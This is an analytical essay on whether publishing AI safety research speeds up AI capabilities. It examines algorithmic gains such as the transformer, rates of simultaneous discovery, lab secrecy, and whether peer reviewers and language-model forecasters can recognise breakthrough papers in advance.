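An experiment from September 2026, which Gundlach and colleagues cite in their discussion of data, seems at first to contradict them. It combined publicly available model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public collections of training text from the same years. The oldest recipe was that of GPT-2, the language model OpenAI released in 2019, and the newest was that of OLMo-2, an openly documented model. At 10^19 operations, the better data gave a gain of 12.0× and the better recipes 3.7×. (That the Chinchilla correction is also worth 3.7× is a coincidence.)

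The results conflict less than they seem to, because the experiment excludes both large changes. It starts in 2019 with recipes that are all already transformers, so it doesn't measure the gain from adopting them. It also doesn't measure the Chinchilla correction, since the experimenters looked for the best balance between model size and training text for each combination. The results disagree little about the remaining changes. Gundlach and colleagues also find that other changes to the model gave only a few-fold gain, and they did not test data in their own experiments.

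The two studies also measured performance differently. Gundlach and colleagues used the loss on a fixed collection of text, a measure that would have made little sense for models trained on different collections. The 2026 experiment used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Filtering web pages for educational material can raise scores on such tests a lot without making a model much better at predicting ordinary text.

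The data gains seem to have come from many modest steps. In 2019 the training text consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 developers were collecting far more of the web and training classifiers to choose the pages most likely to improve a model. Data efficiency improved by a factor of 1.51 a year on average, against 1.24 for recipes, though not every new collection did better on the tests. At the measured combined rate of 1.57 a year, the newest recipe and data together were about 15 times as efficient as the 2019 pair, less than the 44 times that multiplying the separate gains (12.0 for data and 3.7 for recipes) would give.

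These models were also small, and careful filtering may matter less for large ones, which have more capacity to learn from mediocre text. Changes to the recipe may matter more at the frontier. Many of these changes mainly make it possible for labs to use more compute, by keeping training stable or letting models handle longer texts. A comparison at 10^19 operations mostly doesn't measure this benefit.

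Reasoning models brought another large gain. These models write out a long chain of steps before answering, and developers train them on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's newsletter lists an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that, for early reasoning models, the gain on difficult science and mathematics tests was equivalent to using roughly 10× the training compute. That is larger than the gain from the Chinchilla correction. However, Gundlach and colleagues point out that reasoning models cost much more to run because they produce much more text for each answer.

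Forethought thinks this kind of training was probably the largest single leap in AI performance in the last few years, and suspects that the gain from it grows with scale. A model can only learn from its successes if it sometimes succeeds, and a very small model may almost never solve a hard problem. But nobody has measured the gain across scales, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer. The 10× figure is also of little use for judging today's reasoning models, which can do things that older models may not have been able to do with any amount of compute.

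Reasoning is one of several large improvements that developers make after initial training. The Epoch AI newsletter also lists a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues that usually put the gain from each such technique at 5× to 30×. These gains apply to particular tasks, so multiplying them together would not give a valid total. Still, they suggest that improvements of around 10× may be more common than the history of network designs implies, which does not fit well with the critic's view that a single idea dominates.

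The leading labs may know of many improvements they never publish. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every frontier company regularly finds small gains of about 1.2×, sometimes medium ones of about 2× and once in a while very large ones of about 10×. About 13 small gains, compounded, equal one very large one, so the small gains contribute more in total if labs find more than 13 of them for each very large one. Amodei did not say how often each size occurs.

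Byrnes doubts that these gains can add up to the thousands-fold improvement since 2018 that Amodei's account seems to imply. One reason is possible double counting. Suppose a lab buys more chips, and the difficulty of connecting them reduces the share of their capacity it can use from 60 to 40 percent. If its engineers get the share back to 60 percent, they may report a 1.5× gain, although the lab has only recovered what it lost by expanding. Anyone who counts both this gain and the additional chips counts part of the same progress twice.

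### The older dispute over whether progress is lumpy

In 2008, well before there were large language models, the economist Robin Hanson and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky debated at length whether a few ideas or many drive AI progress. Hanson expected AI to develop like most other technologies, through many small innovations by many groups, so that no single project would get far ahead. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights could produce an enormous jump. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly modest changes to an ape's brain produced a species that could reach the moon.

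Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, later defended a view closer to Hanson's. He argued that many people try to build any valuable invention, so a slightly worse version will usually exist before the one that changes the world. On this view, AI can progress very fast, but each step is small compared with the progress before it.

The transformer's history partly supports both views. This single design change accounts for most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But its full benefits took years to arrive. On the fitted curves, its advantage over the LSTM grows from about 60× at 10^18 operations to 1,300× at 10^22, and labs took years to build models that large. Someone who tracked only the performance of the best models would have seen fairly steady improvement, as Hanson and Christiano predicted. The argument against safety publishing requires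 only that a few ideas account for much of the progress, so smooth performance curves are weak evidence against it.

Byrnes considers how much more efficient people can make an approach once they have started working on it. They might quickly get close to the best that their hardware and data allow, or they might spend thousands of person-years finding improvements that together make the approach many orders of magnitude more efficient. Byrnes favors the first view and associates it with Christiano, who suggested in 2018 that 20 good graduate students with the AI knowledge of 1990 but the other technology of 2017 could plausibly get close to the best results of 2017 in three years.

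Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports that view. Byrnes estimates that, apart from the transformer and its proper tuning, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 probably amount to less than 10×, or about 30 percent a year. The estimate excludes data, longer texts, reasoning and better use of hardware, several of which Byrnes considers very important.

As a check, Byrnes looked at a small model called nanochat, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests the reduction could be 6× from cheaper hardware, 8× from better data, 5× from better learning methods and 2.5× from better use of the hardware. These factors multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to show that the numbers could fit, so they are weak evidence of the real breakdown.

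A commenter objected that Byrnes relied too heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, who tested about six innovations, when the field had produced more than 40. The commenter listed many from recent Chinese models, including a training procedure called Muon that gave a gain of about 2× by itself. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper covered only the period up to 2023. Byrnes first estimated a gain of 3× to 5× beyond the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, then raised this to 10× after such comments. A longer list of modest gains could raise the estimate again, although the ablations suggest that one can't simply multiply the gains.

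Byrnes disagrees with Christiano about what happens when somebody finds a different approach to AI. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to eventually replace language models, one that doesn't get its abilities from training data and needs very little compute to reach human-level ability. If researchers also get close to the limits of the new approach quickly, the step from the first working version to a very powerful system could be short. The insight behind it would then matter more than the transformer, whose full advantage appeared only after years of growth in compute.

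Byrnes acknowledges having no experience training language models and calls this kind of analogy weak evidence. The expectation of a new approach comes from Byrnes's other work, and the history of language models can't confirm it. But that history suggests we shouldn't treat the transformer as an upper limit on how much one idea can contribute, because the transformer's measured gain was still growing at the largest scale anyone has estimated.

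## How much sooner an insight arrives because of one paper

However large an idea's compute-equivalent gain is, the harm from publishing it depends on how long the field would otherwise have gone without it.

### Calculating counterfactual acceleration

Suppose a safety paper contains an idea worth 10×, and another group would have published the same idea nine months later. Without the paper, people would get the idea nine months late, but they would then have at least as many chips, and know at least as much about everything else, as people had on the day the paper actually came out. They could therefore make the same progress from there, nine months behind. So the paper brings later milestones forward by at most about nine months.

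The acceleration can be much smaller, because the rest of the field keeps advancing. Suppose that effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods) grows tenfold a year from everything except this idea, and that the idea doesn't change that pace. The table shows when AI reaches various multiples of today's effective compute.

| Effective compute, relative to today | With the paper | Without the paper | Acceleration |
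|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | at once | 5.7 months | 5.7 months |
| 10× | at once | 9 months | 9 months |
| 30× | 5.7 months | 9 months | 3.3 months |
| 100× | 12 months | 12 months | none |
| 1,000× | 24 months | 24 months | none |

The paper puts the field ahead by a factor of ten for nine months. The lead then disappears, and systems at 1,000× arrive on the same day as they would have without the paper.

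That is too kind to the defender of publishing, since an early idea usually helps people find the next one and may attract investment. If other progress ran 20 percent faster during those nine months, the field would fit 10.8 months of ordinary progress into them, and would still be 1.8 months ahead after the rediscovery. It would keep the full nine months only if all other progress had to wait for the idea. In general:

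acceleration of later milestones ≈ (time until somebody else supplies the idea) × (share of that lead that lasts)

In the example, the share is 0.2. Applying it to the critic's one-in-10,000 chance of a six-month speedup would cut the expected acceleration from 26 minutes per paper to about five.

How long the remaining lead lasts depends on how much AI progress speeds up further progress. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. If the loop is weak, efficiency grows at a falling percentage rate unless the number of researchers or chips increases, so a world that is ahead loses some of its efficiency lead, whereas a strong loop widens that lead. They roughly estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain an acceleration by itself,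 though it is getting stronger.

The lead in efficiency can shrink without the lead in time shrinking. If the numbers of researchers and chips stay fixed, the world without the paper goes through the same stages 1.8 months later, however strong the loop is. In this kind of model, the lead in months shrinks when researchers and chips keep increasing on their own schedule, as they largely have so far.

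The nine-month ceiling may not hold if chip makers and programmers commit to a rival design while the field waits, because labs may then take years to switch. In that case the relevant delay lasts until labs would have adopted the idea, which can be long after someone else publishes it.

### What the 2017 transformer paper added

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added attention to a recurrent translation system in 2014, almost three years before the transformer came out. Before attention, such systems had to compress the whole source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers. With attention, the system could draw on individual source words while producing each word of the translation, but it still had to process the words in order.

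In 2016 Parikh and colleagues at Google built a model without recurrence for an easier task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their decomposable attention model compared every word of one sentence with every word of the other. With about 380,000 parameters, it beat much larger recurrent models, even though its basic version ignored word order. One of its developers, Jakob Uszkoreit, later co-wrote the transformer paper.

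Other groups were replacing recurrence with convolutions, which combine each word with its neighbors and can process all positions in parallel. With convolutions, distant words influence each other only through many stacked layers. Researchers at Facebook published a convolutional translation system in May 2017, five weeks before the transformer. It already had skip connections, information about word positions, and attention from the translation to the source sentence.

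The transformer paper took the remaining step of removing both recurrence and convolution, by also using attention within the source sentence and within the translation. Each layer ran several attention operations in parallel, which let the model pick up different relationships between words. The experiment was also convincing. On a standard English-to-German test, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the training compute of Facebook's system, which scored 25.2. The larger transformer scored 28.4.

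Nobody can say how long the field would have taken without the transformer paper. A delay of about a year seems more plausible than one of five, because two of the richest companies in the world were trying to train translation systems in parallel and the main parts of the design had already been published. By the measure in the previous section, the transformer's gain over the LSTM equaled more than five and a half years of progress, so even the standard example of a key insight may have sped up AI by much less time than the size of that gain suggests.

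The comparison with the LSTM also overstates what the field would have lost without the transformer. Within a decade, labs would have moved from 2017-style LSTMs to the best alternative they could find, so the relevant measure is the transformer's advantage over that alternative.

### Whether another design could have done the job

Later recurrent designs give some idea of how good an alternative could be. An LSTM has to take its steps in order because each update passes the old memory through a nonlinear function. A state-space model, in the versions now used for language, updates its memory by a linear rule:

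new memory = a × old memory + b × new input

Two such updates in a row are equivalent to one update of the same form, with the two values of a multiplied together, so a chip can process separate stretches of text at the same time and combine the results afterward. In Mamba, which Gu and Dao published in late 2023, a and b also depend on the current input, so the model can learn what to keep and what to discard. Mamba models of up to about 3 billion parameters matched transformers about twice their size on standard language tests.

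In 2024, Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia ran a larger comparison, using models with 8 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens (pieces of text). Pure state-space models equaled or beat the transformer on many tests but did worse on tasks that require copying or looking up details from earlier in the text, as one would expect from a memory of fixed size. A hybrid with attention in only about 7 percent of its layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by an average of 2.65 points. In 2025, the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot released larger models that keep conventional attention in only a quarter of the layers where a transformer would use it.

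So a good language model seems to need some attention, but much less than the 2017 transformer uses. Recurrent models already had attention before the transformer existed. Without the transformer paper, researchers might have arrived at a hybrid by adding parallel training to recurrent networks. Bradbury and colleagues had already published a recurrent design in 2016 that ran most of its computation in parallel.

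However, the state-space models came more than six years after the transformer, and their developers knew what performance was possible and could use training methods, data and software built for transformers. These results show that substitutes exist, but not that anybody would have found a good one by 2018 or 2019.

### How often two groups have the same idea

Simultaneous discoveries are common. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed about 150 of them in 1922, and the sociologist Robert Merton, who called them multiples, collected 261 in 1961. Merton also observed that people had repeatedly discovered the phenomenon itself since at least the early 19th century, as (Roughly) Daily (2025) recounts. According to the historian Brooke, Merton considered multiples the rule and explained single discoveries as multiples in which the first discoverer preempted everyone else. The legal scholar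 Lemley writes in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that almost every significant new technology was invented by two or more teams at nearly the same time.

Publishing a key insight in AI would rarely matter much if other researchers usually found the same insight at about the same time. A list of famous cases can't show how often simultaneous discovery happens, because nobody lists the discoveries that were made only once. Famous discoveries are also more likely than others to have known co-discoverers, because many people were pursuing them and historians have looked hard for those who didn't get the credit.

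Studies that start from a whole body of research find far fewer independent discoveries. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 percent said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If those surveyed were on average halfway through their projects, about 2.5 percent of projects are eventually scooped. In evolutionary medicine, 5.6 percent of new technical terms were introduced by two or more papers in the same year, though some of those papers had the same author. US patent records suggest a rate of only about 0.02 percent.

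The best data come from structural biology, where journals require teams to deposit each protein structure in a shared database before publication. The database keeps each deposit hidden for two to six months, so researchers can use its records to identify when two teams finished the same work without seeing each other's results. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found 1,611 such races, involving about 5 percent of the 67,297 projects studied. Biologists surveyed for the paper estimated a 27 percent chance of being scooped between submission and publication, but the actual chance was about 3 percent. AI researchers who feel that rivals are close behind may also be overestimating this risk.

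Clancy uses these rates to estimate how long it would take someone else to discover an idea. If the chance of rediscovery is 2 to 3 percent a year, there is a 54 to 67 percent chance that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years. This probably underestimates rediscovery in structural biology, because the 3 percent covers only the last few months of a project and leaves out teams that gave up before depositing anything. Three percent over four months is about 9 percent a year. But even at 10 percent a year, the average wait is about ten years, far longer than the nine months in the example above.

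But important ideas attract more people. Hill and Stein argue in *Race to the Bottom* that the projects with the highest potential draw the most competitors. In their data, the most popular group of proteins has almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an ordinary idea has a 2.5 percent chance of rediscovery each year, the average wait is 40 years. If 50 times as many people searching means 50 times the rate, the average wait falls to about ten months. Teams in the most competitive races also deposited their results two months faster than teams working on lower-priority proteins, according to Kellogg Insight (2025).

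How much sooner an insight arrives therefore depends largely on whether people can tell in advance that it will matter. Hill and Stein predicted each protein's importance from information available before anyone started working on it. Clancy concludes that the ideas most at risk of going undiscovered are those that turn out to be important but didn't look important beforehand. The transformer was partly such an idea. Faster translation was obviously valuable in 2017, but very few people foresaw that the design would underlie general-purpose AI.

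Two recent studies argue that breakthroughs are usually made more than once at about the same time, but neither avoids the problem with famous cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced earlier work, and counted those that shared the same most-cited reference as independent discoveries of the same thing. This sample includes only successful papers, and two papers can build on the same source without making the same discovery. One of their examples of independent discovery is the double helix, even though Watson and Crick worked it out with the help of Rosalind Franklin's data. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025), in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, examined the ten landmark papers on which two measures of disruptiveness disagreed most. All ten involved either a simultaneous discovery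 or one discovery split between two papers. But the measures disagree because of such pairs, so these ten cases are weak evidence about the hundreds of other landmark papers in the data.

Researchers' topics also diverge when they can't read each other's work. Clancy describes how the First World War cut citations of enemy scientists' papers by 85 percent, and how the two sides' research topics then diverged year by year. During the Cold War, the American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck for 20 years on a problem that Soviet mathematicians knew a lot about. On the other hand, counting only identical discoveries underestimates how replaceable an idea is, because AI progress can come from a different idea that does the same job, as the hybrid models nearly do.

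This evidence suggests that safety projects differ in how much sooner they make an insight arrive. A safety team that improves something every lab is working on, such as getting models to follow instructions, probably has many rivals who would soon have found the same improvement. A team with an unusual theory of how networks learn may have none. That team is less likely to find anything that helps capabilities, but if it does, the field might otherwise have taken years to find it.

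### Ideas found through scaling and ideas that sat unused

The view of AI progress held by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, implies that without a given paper, its insight would arrive only a little later. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes progress mainly to growing computing power and regards new algorithms "largely as discoveries along the path of scaling." Pachocki adds that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go along with access to compute. If labs meet the same obstacles at the same scale, and can test solutions only then, several labs will find similar solutions at about the same time.

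OpenAI's history fits this. Pachocki notes that the company was scaling up recurrent networks to model language before it built the first GPT. The plan to train on large amounts of text and see what the model learned didn't depend on the transformer. Researchers who kept scaling up recurrent networks would soon have found that training them one step at a time was too slow, which would have given them good reason to look for an architecture that could be trained in parallel.

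The correlation with compute has other possible explanations. Labs with the most chips also hire many of the best researchers and hear about new ideas early. Pachocki also helps run a company that succeeded by scaling, which may make the role of compute look larger to him.

Some ideas also went unused for years even though compute was not the main obstacle. Diffusion models, which generate images by learning to reverse the gradual addition of noise, date from 2015. They attracted little attention until 2020, when researchers at Berkeley showed that a simplified version produced excellent images. Training it on a standard set of small pictures took less than a day on eight chips, so a well-equipped university group could probably have done it two or three years earlier. Other long waits fit Pachocki's account better. Mixture-of-experts designs go back to 1991, but they save the most compute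 when a network is too large to run in full for every piece of text, and hardly any networks were that large at the time.

Long waits occur in other sciences too. Researchers at Indiana University searched 22 million papers and found dozens of "Sleeping Beauties," which lay dormant for years before people suddenly took them up, according to Scientific American's *Some of the Best Science Can Slumber for Years*. Scientists from other fields often rediscovered them, and sometimes their theories had become testable.

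Neglected ideas support the critic's argument, because one paper on such an idea could bring an insight forward by years. That paper may not be the one that introduced the idea. The 2015 diffusion paper had a limited effect until somebody made the method work well. A safety researcher who shows convincingly that an old, ignored idea works could therefore speed up AI more than the person who first thought of it.

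### What changes when labs keep ideas secret

Publishing an idea doesn't directly advance the frontier if the leading lab already uses it. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the lab has the idea, and that if it doesn't, it would take nine months to find it without the paper. The paper then speeds up the frontier by an expected 40 percent of nine months, or 3.6 months, and by less if that head start shrinks over time. The author usually can't check whether the lab has the idea, and searching published papers won't help.

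In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to measure how much companies know that others don't. They collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then regressed each model's score on its compute, release period and developer, with a residual for whatever those three don't explain. The release period term captures methods that everybody learned, and the developer term captures what a particular company knows that others don't.

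Microsoft used compute about 61 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek used it 2.3 times as efficiently. Methods that spread through the whole field raised efficiency a further 7.5-fold. But these factors mattered much less for the best models, whose training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Compute accounted for 77 percent of the top model's performance in the earliest period and 88 percent in the latest.

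At face value, the result favors the defender because it gives algorithms only a small part in frontier progress, but it may understate that part. The regression assumes that a tenfold increase in compute brings the same benefit whatever methods a developer uses, so gains from an innovation that helps mainly in large models can be counted as a benefit of compute. Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer had the same problem. Mertens and colleagues found no significant change in the benefit of compute over time, but they had only two and a half years of data and left out reasoning models.

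The data are also thinnest for the leading companies, where secrecy matters most. These companies don't disclose their training compute, so the study relies on outside estimates for some of the largest models. GPT-4.5, the top model in the latest period, scored well below what the regression predicts for its compute. It may have been inefficient, or the estimate of its compute may be too high, which would exaggerate the role of scale. When the researchers dropped all models whose compute was estimated this way, compute was still the main driver of frontier performance.

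The study's coefficients imply an advantage of about 10× for OpenAI over small developers, but the uncertainty range is roughly 0.2× to 550×. Anthropic's figure is about as uncertain. The study therefore can't establish whether the companies most outsiders regard as leaders had important secrets.

A developer's advantage also isn't necessarily an idea that a paper could reveal. Microsoft trained its small Phi models largely on text written by bigger models, and the compute used for those bigger models isn't counted. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After adjusting for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, so much of the difference probably comes from what each model was for and how well its training went.

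If even a small part of the gap between developers consists of ideas that would fit in a paper, publishing them could help weaker labs considerably without giving the leader anything new. It can still affect the frontier indirectly, because a leader with rivals close behind has more reason to hurry. If no lab has an idea yet, publishing it can matter more when labs are secretive, because each lab would otherwise have to find it on its own.

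## Whether reviewers and forecasters recognize breakthroughs in advance

*Attention is All you Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, appeared at the 2017 meeting of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. The paper's reviews are public, so anyone can read how three experts judged a key insight before it changed the field.

The most enthusiastic reviewer called the paper a clear accept and expected it to have a significant effect on language processing "almost instantly." The reviewer said it was "already the talk of the community" and that many people were trying to reproduce the results. The reviewer had spent a lot of time rebuilding the model and found it sensitive to how it was trained. A simple training procedure that worked for LSTMs seemed to fail, and the learning rate schedule mattered a great deal. But the reviewer found none of the underlying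 techniques strikingly novel, and instead credited the paper with combining them and getting the details right.

Another reviewer did call the architecture entirely novel, but put its advantage over earlier translation systems at about one point on the standard score. This reviewer wanted significance tests, and results on long sentences to check that the model handled distant words well. The last reviewer wrote a short, friendly review and hoped for a more in-depth version. All three discussed translation and closely related language tasks, and none suggested that the design might write software or power general-purpose assistants. The paper went slightly further and mentioned plans to try images, audio and video.

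Nobody had asked the reviewers to predict the next decade, so the lack of predictions in their reviews is weak evidence about what they would have said. But the reviews help to distinguish three abilities that people often confuse. The reviewers could see that a result was good, but they did not write that it would matter far beyond its own field. They also never had to pick a key insight out of thousands of papers before anyone had tested it, which a safety field would need to do to hold back only its most dangerous work.

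The reviews also came too late to keep the idea private, because the paper had been public since June 2017 and people were already talking about it. To hold it back, someone at Google would have had to recognize its importance before it was released.

### Recognition inside a lab

People inside a lab sometimes recognize an important result early. Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023 an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that made the team confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models. Pachocki and a colleague spent that night at the office, thinking mostly about the prospect of machines "meaningfully smarter than ourselves" within their lifetimes. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. If the recollection is accurate, the company recognized the importance of its results more than a year before outsiders could try the model,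 early enough to keep the method secret.

This is good evidence that insiders can recognize a large advance, but they had an easier task than a safety researcher with a new idea. They had experimental results, and they knew how much compute their company could devote to the method. A university group with a promising result in a small model has neither advantage, and some effects appear only at scale.

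Pachocki also wrote the account three years later, after reasoning models had worked, and doesn't mention how often OpenAI researchers felt equally sure about a project that then failed. In the same essay, Pachocki describes large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the lab. To judge how well insiders recognize breakthroughs, we would need their failed predictions as well as their successful ones.

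### What review scores predict

Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, the program chairs of the 2014 NeurIPS conference, sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two committees that reviewed them independently. The committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the 166 papers that completed the process, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Two committees choosing at random would have rejected more than three quarters of each other's choices. The experiment was small, so its estimates are imprecise. If the conference had repeated the whole process, between 38 and 64 percent of the accepted papers might have been accepted again.

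Because committees can agree and still be wrong, Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, checked whether papers with higher review scores had been cited more seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between the average review score and the logarithm of the number of citations was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Reviewers had also answered a yes-or-no question about whether a paper was different enough from typical submissions that it could have a major impact. These answers correlated with later citations at 0.16 and so accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation. The best predictor was the reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more certain about clearly written papers, and that clear papers attract more citations.

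Cortes and Lawrence also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers. Among these, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.22. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

Part of this difference may come from how the papers were selected. The conference accepted papers largely because of their scores, so the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and scores that barely vary can't predict much. Similarly, height is a poor guide to who plays best among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall. Srinivasan and Morgenstern (2021), in *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review*, read the 2014 experiment more favorably, describing the scores as moderately correlated with citations. Both readings can be right, since scores can separate weak papers from decent ones without ranking the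 decent ones.

A correlation across hundreds of papers is also a poor test of whether reviewers recognize breakthroughs, because it can be close to zero even if they spotted the most important paper of the year. Suppose the most cited accepted paper was four standard deviations above the average in citations, on a logarithmic scale, and reviewers scored it two and a half standard deviations above the average. That would be an impressive success, but it would add only about 0.02 to the correlation.

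### Papers that reviewers rejected or everyone overlooked

The rejected papers provide more direct evidence. Some of them later collected thousands of citations. The conference accepted the two most cited submissions that Cortes and Lawrence could trace and rejected the third. Random choices would probably have done worse, since the conference accepted only a quarter of all submissions. But three papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and a method that misses one of the top three isn't much use for keeping key insights private.

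ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, has also rejected influential work. In 2013 it rejected word2vec, a method of representing words as lists of numbers that language researchers then used for years, and in January 2024 it rejected the state-space model Mamba. These examples are famous because the papers succeeded, so they can't show how often reviewers make such mistakes. A rejection also doesn't prove that reviewers overlooked a paper's importance, since they can expect it to be influential and still think its experiments are inadequate. Many researchers were already building on Mamba when ICLR rejected it.

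Even a perfect forecast of early citations would miss ideas that catch on late. The paper that introduced diffusion models came out in March 2015, so a five-year citation count for it stops in March 2020, three months before the Berkeley paper that made the approach famous. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that papers with great potential may receive few citations at first, which is a problem for training a forecaster on citations.

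### Predicting which of two ideas will work

Reviewers see finished papers, including the results. Several recent experiments have tested whether people or language models can predict the results from a description of the idea.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could read descriptions of two methods and predict which one had won on most of the benchmarks. Each pair, such as two techniques for getting past a chatbot's safety training, came from a conference paper that compared them. Language models without special training got about half of the pairs right. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and gave it a tool for searching earlier papers. This system was right on 77 percent of 1,585 test pairs.

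Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 experts in language processing and gave them 45 of the pairs, with five experts judging each pair. The majority opinion was right 48.9 percent of the time, no better than a coin toss, while the system scored 64.4 percent. Combining only the answers of the best expert on each topic gave 60.0 percent. That figure overstates the experts' accuracy, because the researchers chose the best ones by their scores on the same pairs.

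These percentages are rough because there were so few pairs. The system got 29 right and the experts' majority vote got 22, a difference that could be largely due to luck. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each pair, much less than they would spend deciding whether to pursue a project. However, the system did about as well on a separate set of unpublished ideas, with 63.6 percent, so its accuracy didn't come only from memorizing published results.

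In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards, which list how different methods scored on a benchmark. The model picked the better idea 77.1 percent of the time, against 61.1 percent for GPT-5 without such training. So past results contain patterns that help predict new ones, and a model can predict better by learning these patterns than by relying on general knowledge.

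The main weakness of both experiments, as evidence about key insights, is that they mostly ignore how large a win is. Wen and colleagues give the same label to a method that narrowly wins on three benchmarks out of four and one that wins by a huge margin. Mule and colleagues do sort their pairs by the size of the gap, but their widest category covers gaps of around three standard deviations within a leaderboard. A forecaster could score well in either experiment by learning which kinds of small improvement usually work.

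### Predicting what researchers will value

Tong and colleagues use the term "scientific taste" for the ability to judge and propose ideas with the potential for long-term impact. They trained language models to choose which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations, given their titles, abstracts and dates. Their best model was right on 82.7 percent of the pairs in the main test and 83.1 percent of pairs from 2025, after the period covered by its training data. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6 percent on the main test without any special training.

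Although this model had learned only from citations, it also picked the paper with the higher review scores in 88.5 percent of pairs of ICLR papers. It had apparently learned what machine-learning researchers like, which helps predict how most papers will be received. But such a model might give a low rating to a key insight that the field doesn't yet appreciate, for the same reason that people do.

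The score also depends on which pairs the test includes. Tong and colleagues chose pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, which leaves out the close calls. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SCIIMPACT*, required at least a twofold difference in citations, and their best model got 69.9 percent of those pairs right. They also tested six other kinds of impact. The same model scored 83.7 percent at picking prizewinning papers, but Zhu and colleagues warn that models may recognize some famous papers from their training text. It scored only 64.4 percent on downloads of AI models from a public website. Downloads are closer than prizes to what the critic worries about, because they show that developers are using a model.

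Some experiments have found less ability than this. *TastyBench*, an early-stage benchmark, found leading models "quite bad" at predicting how quickly papers gain citations, and suggested that citations were probably a flawed measure of good research. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) tested models without using citations. It gave them the goal and results of a recent paper and asked which of two follow-up projects to pursue, one recommended in that paper and one taken from a similar paper. Eight models chose the paper's own recommendation between 45.0 and 67.5 percent of the time. A simple rule that picks whichever project is worded more like the original paper would have scored 80 percent. The recommended project isn't necessarily the better one, however.

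One of these experiments, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), was about safety research. Experienced safety researchers rated research proposals, and could then discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. *TASTE* kept only the 92 pairs about which the researchers felt strongly. It estimates that a human expert would agree with the preferred answer 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, which is barely distinguishable from guessing with so few pairs.

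A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the test may underestimate both the researchers and the model. The commenter calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the model wrote little and couldn't search the web. With more time, people might agree more often and models might come closer to them.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model shares the researchers' preferences, not that the preferred proposals lead to better research, let alone that anyone can tell which proposals would make AI more capable. An excellent judge of what helps safety may still not notice that a method for making a network easier to interpret also makes it learn faster. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 1,099 machine-learning proposals and the scores that reviewers gave them for soundness. Soundness doesn't distinguish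 breakthroughs from other work either, since the transformer paper was sound and so were many papers that are now almost forgotten.

A safety paper may also offer fewer clues to its importance than the transformer paper did. Reviewers in 2017 could see that the transformer had set a record in translation and took less computation to train. A paper that explains how a network stores facts might contain an equally important idea for model design without reporting any improvement in performance.

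### Why accuracy on pairs says little about the rare extreme paper

Suppose a forecaster has to find the one key insight among 10,000 papers, and would rate it above a randomly chosen ordinary paper 83 percent of the time, about the accuracy that Tong and colleagues' model achieved on citations. The forecaster then rates 17 percent of the ordinary papers above the key insight on average, which is about 1,700 papers. In general:

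ordinary papers rated above the key insight ≈ (1 − accuracy) × number of papers

| Accuracy on pairs that include the key insight | Ordinary papers rated above it, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 64% | 3,600 |
| 83% | 1,700 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 99.99% | 1 |

A forecaster with high accuracy at comparing pairs of papers can therefore be nearly useless for finding one paper in a large pool. Anyone who used it to decide which papers to hold back would have to hold back many harmless ones.

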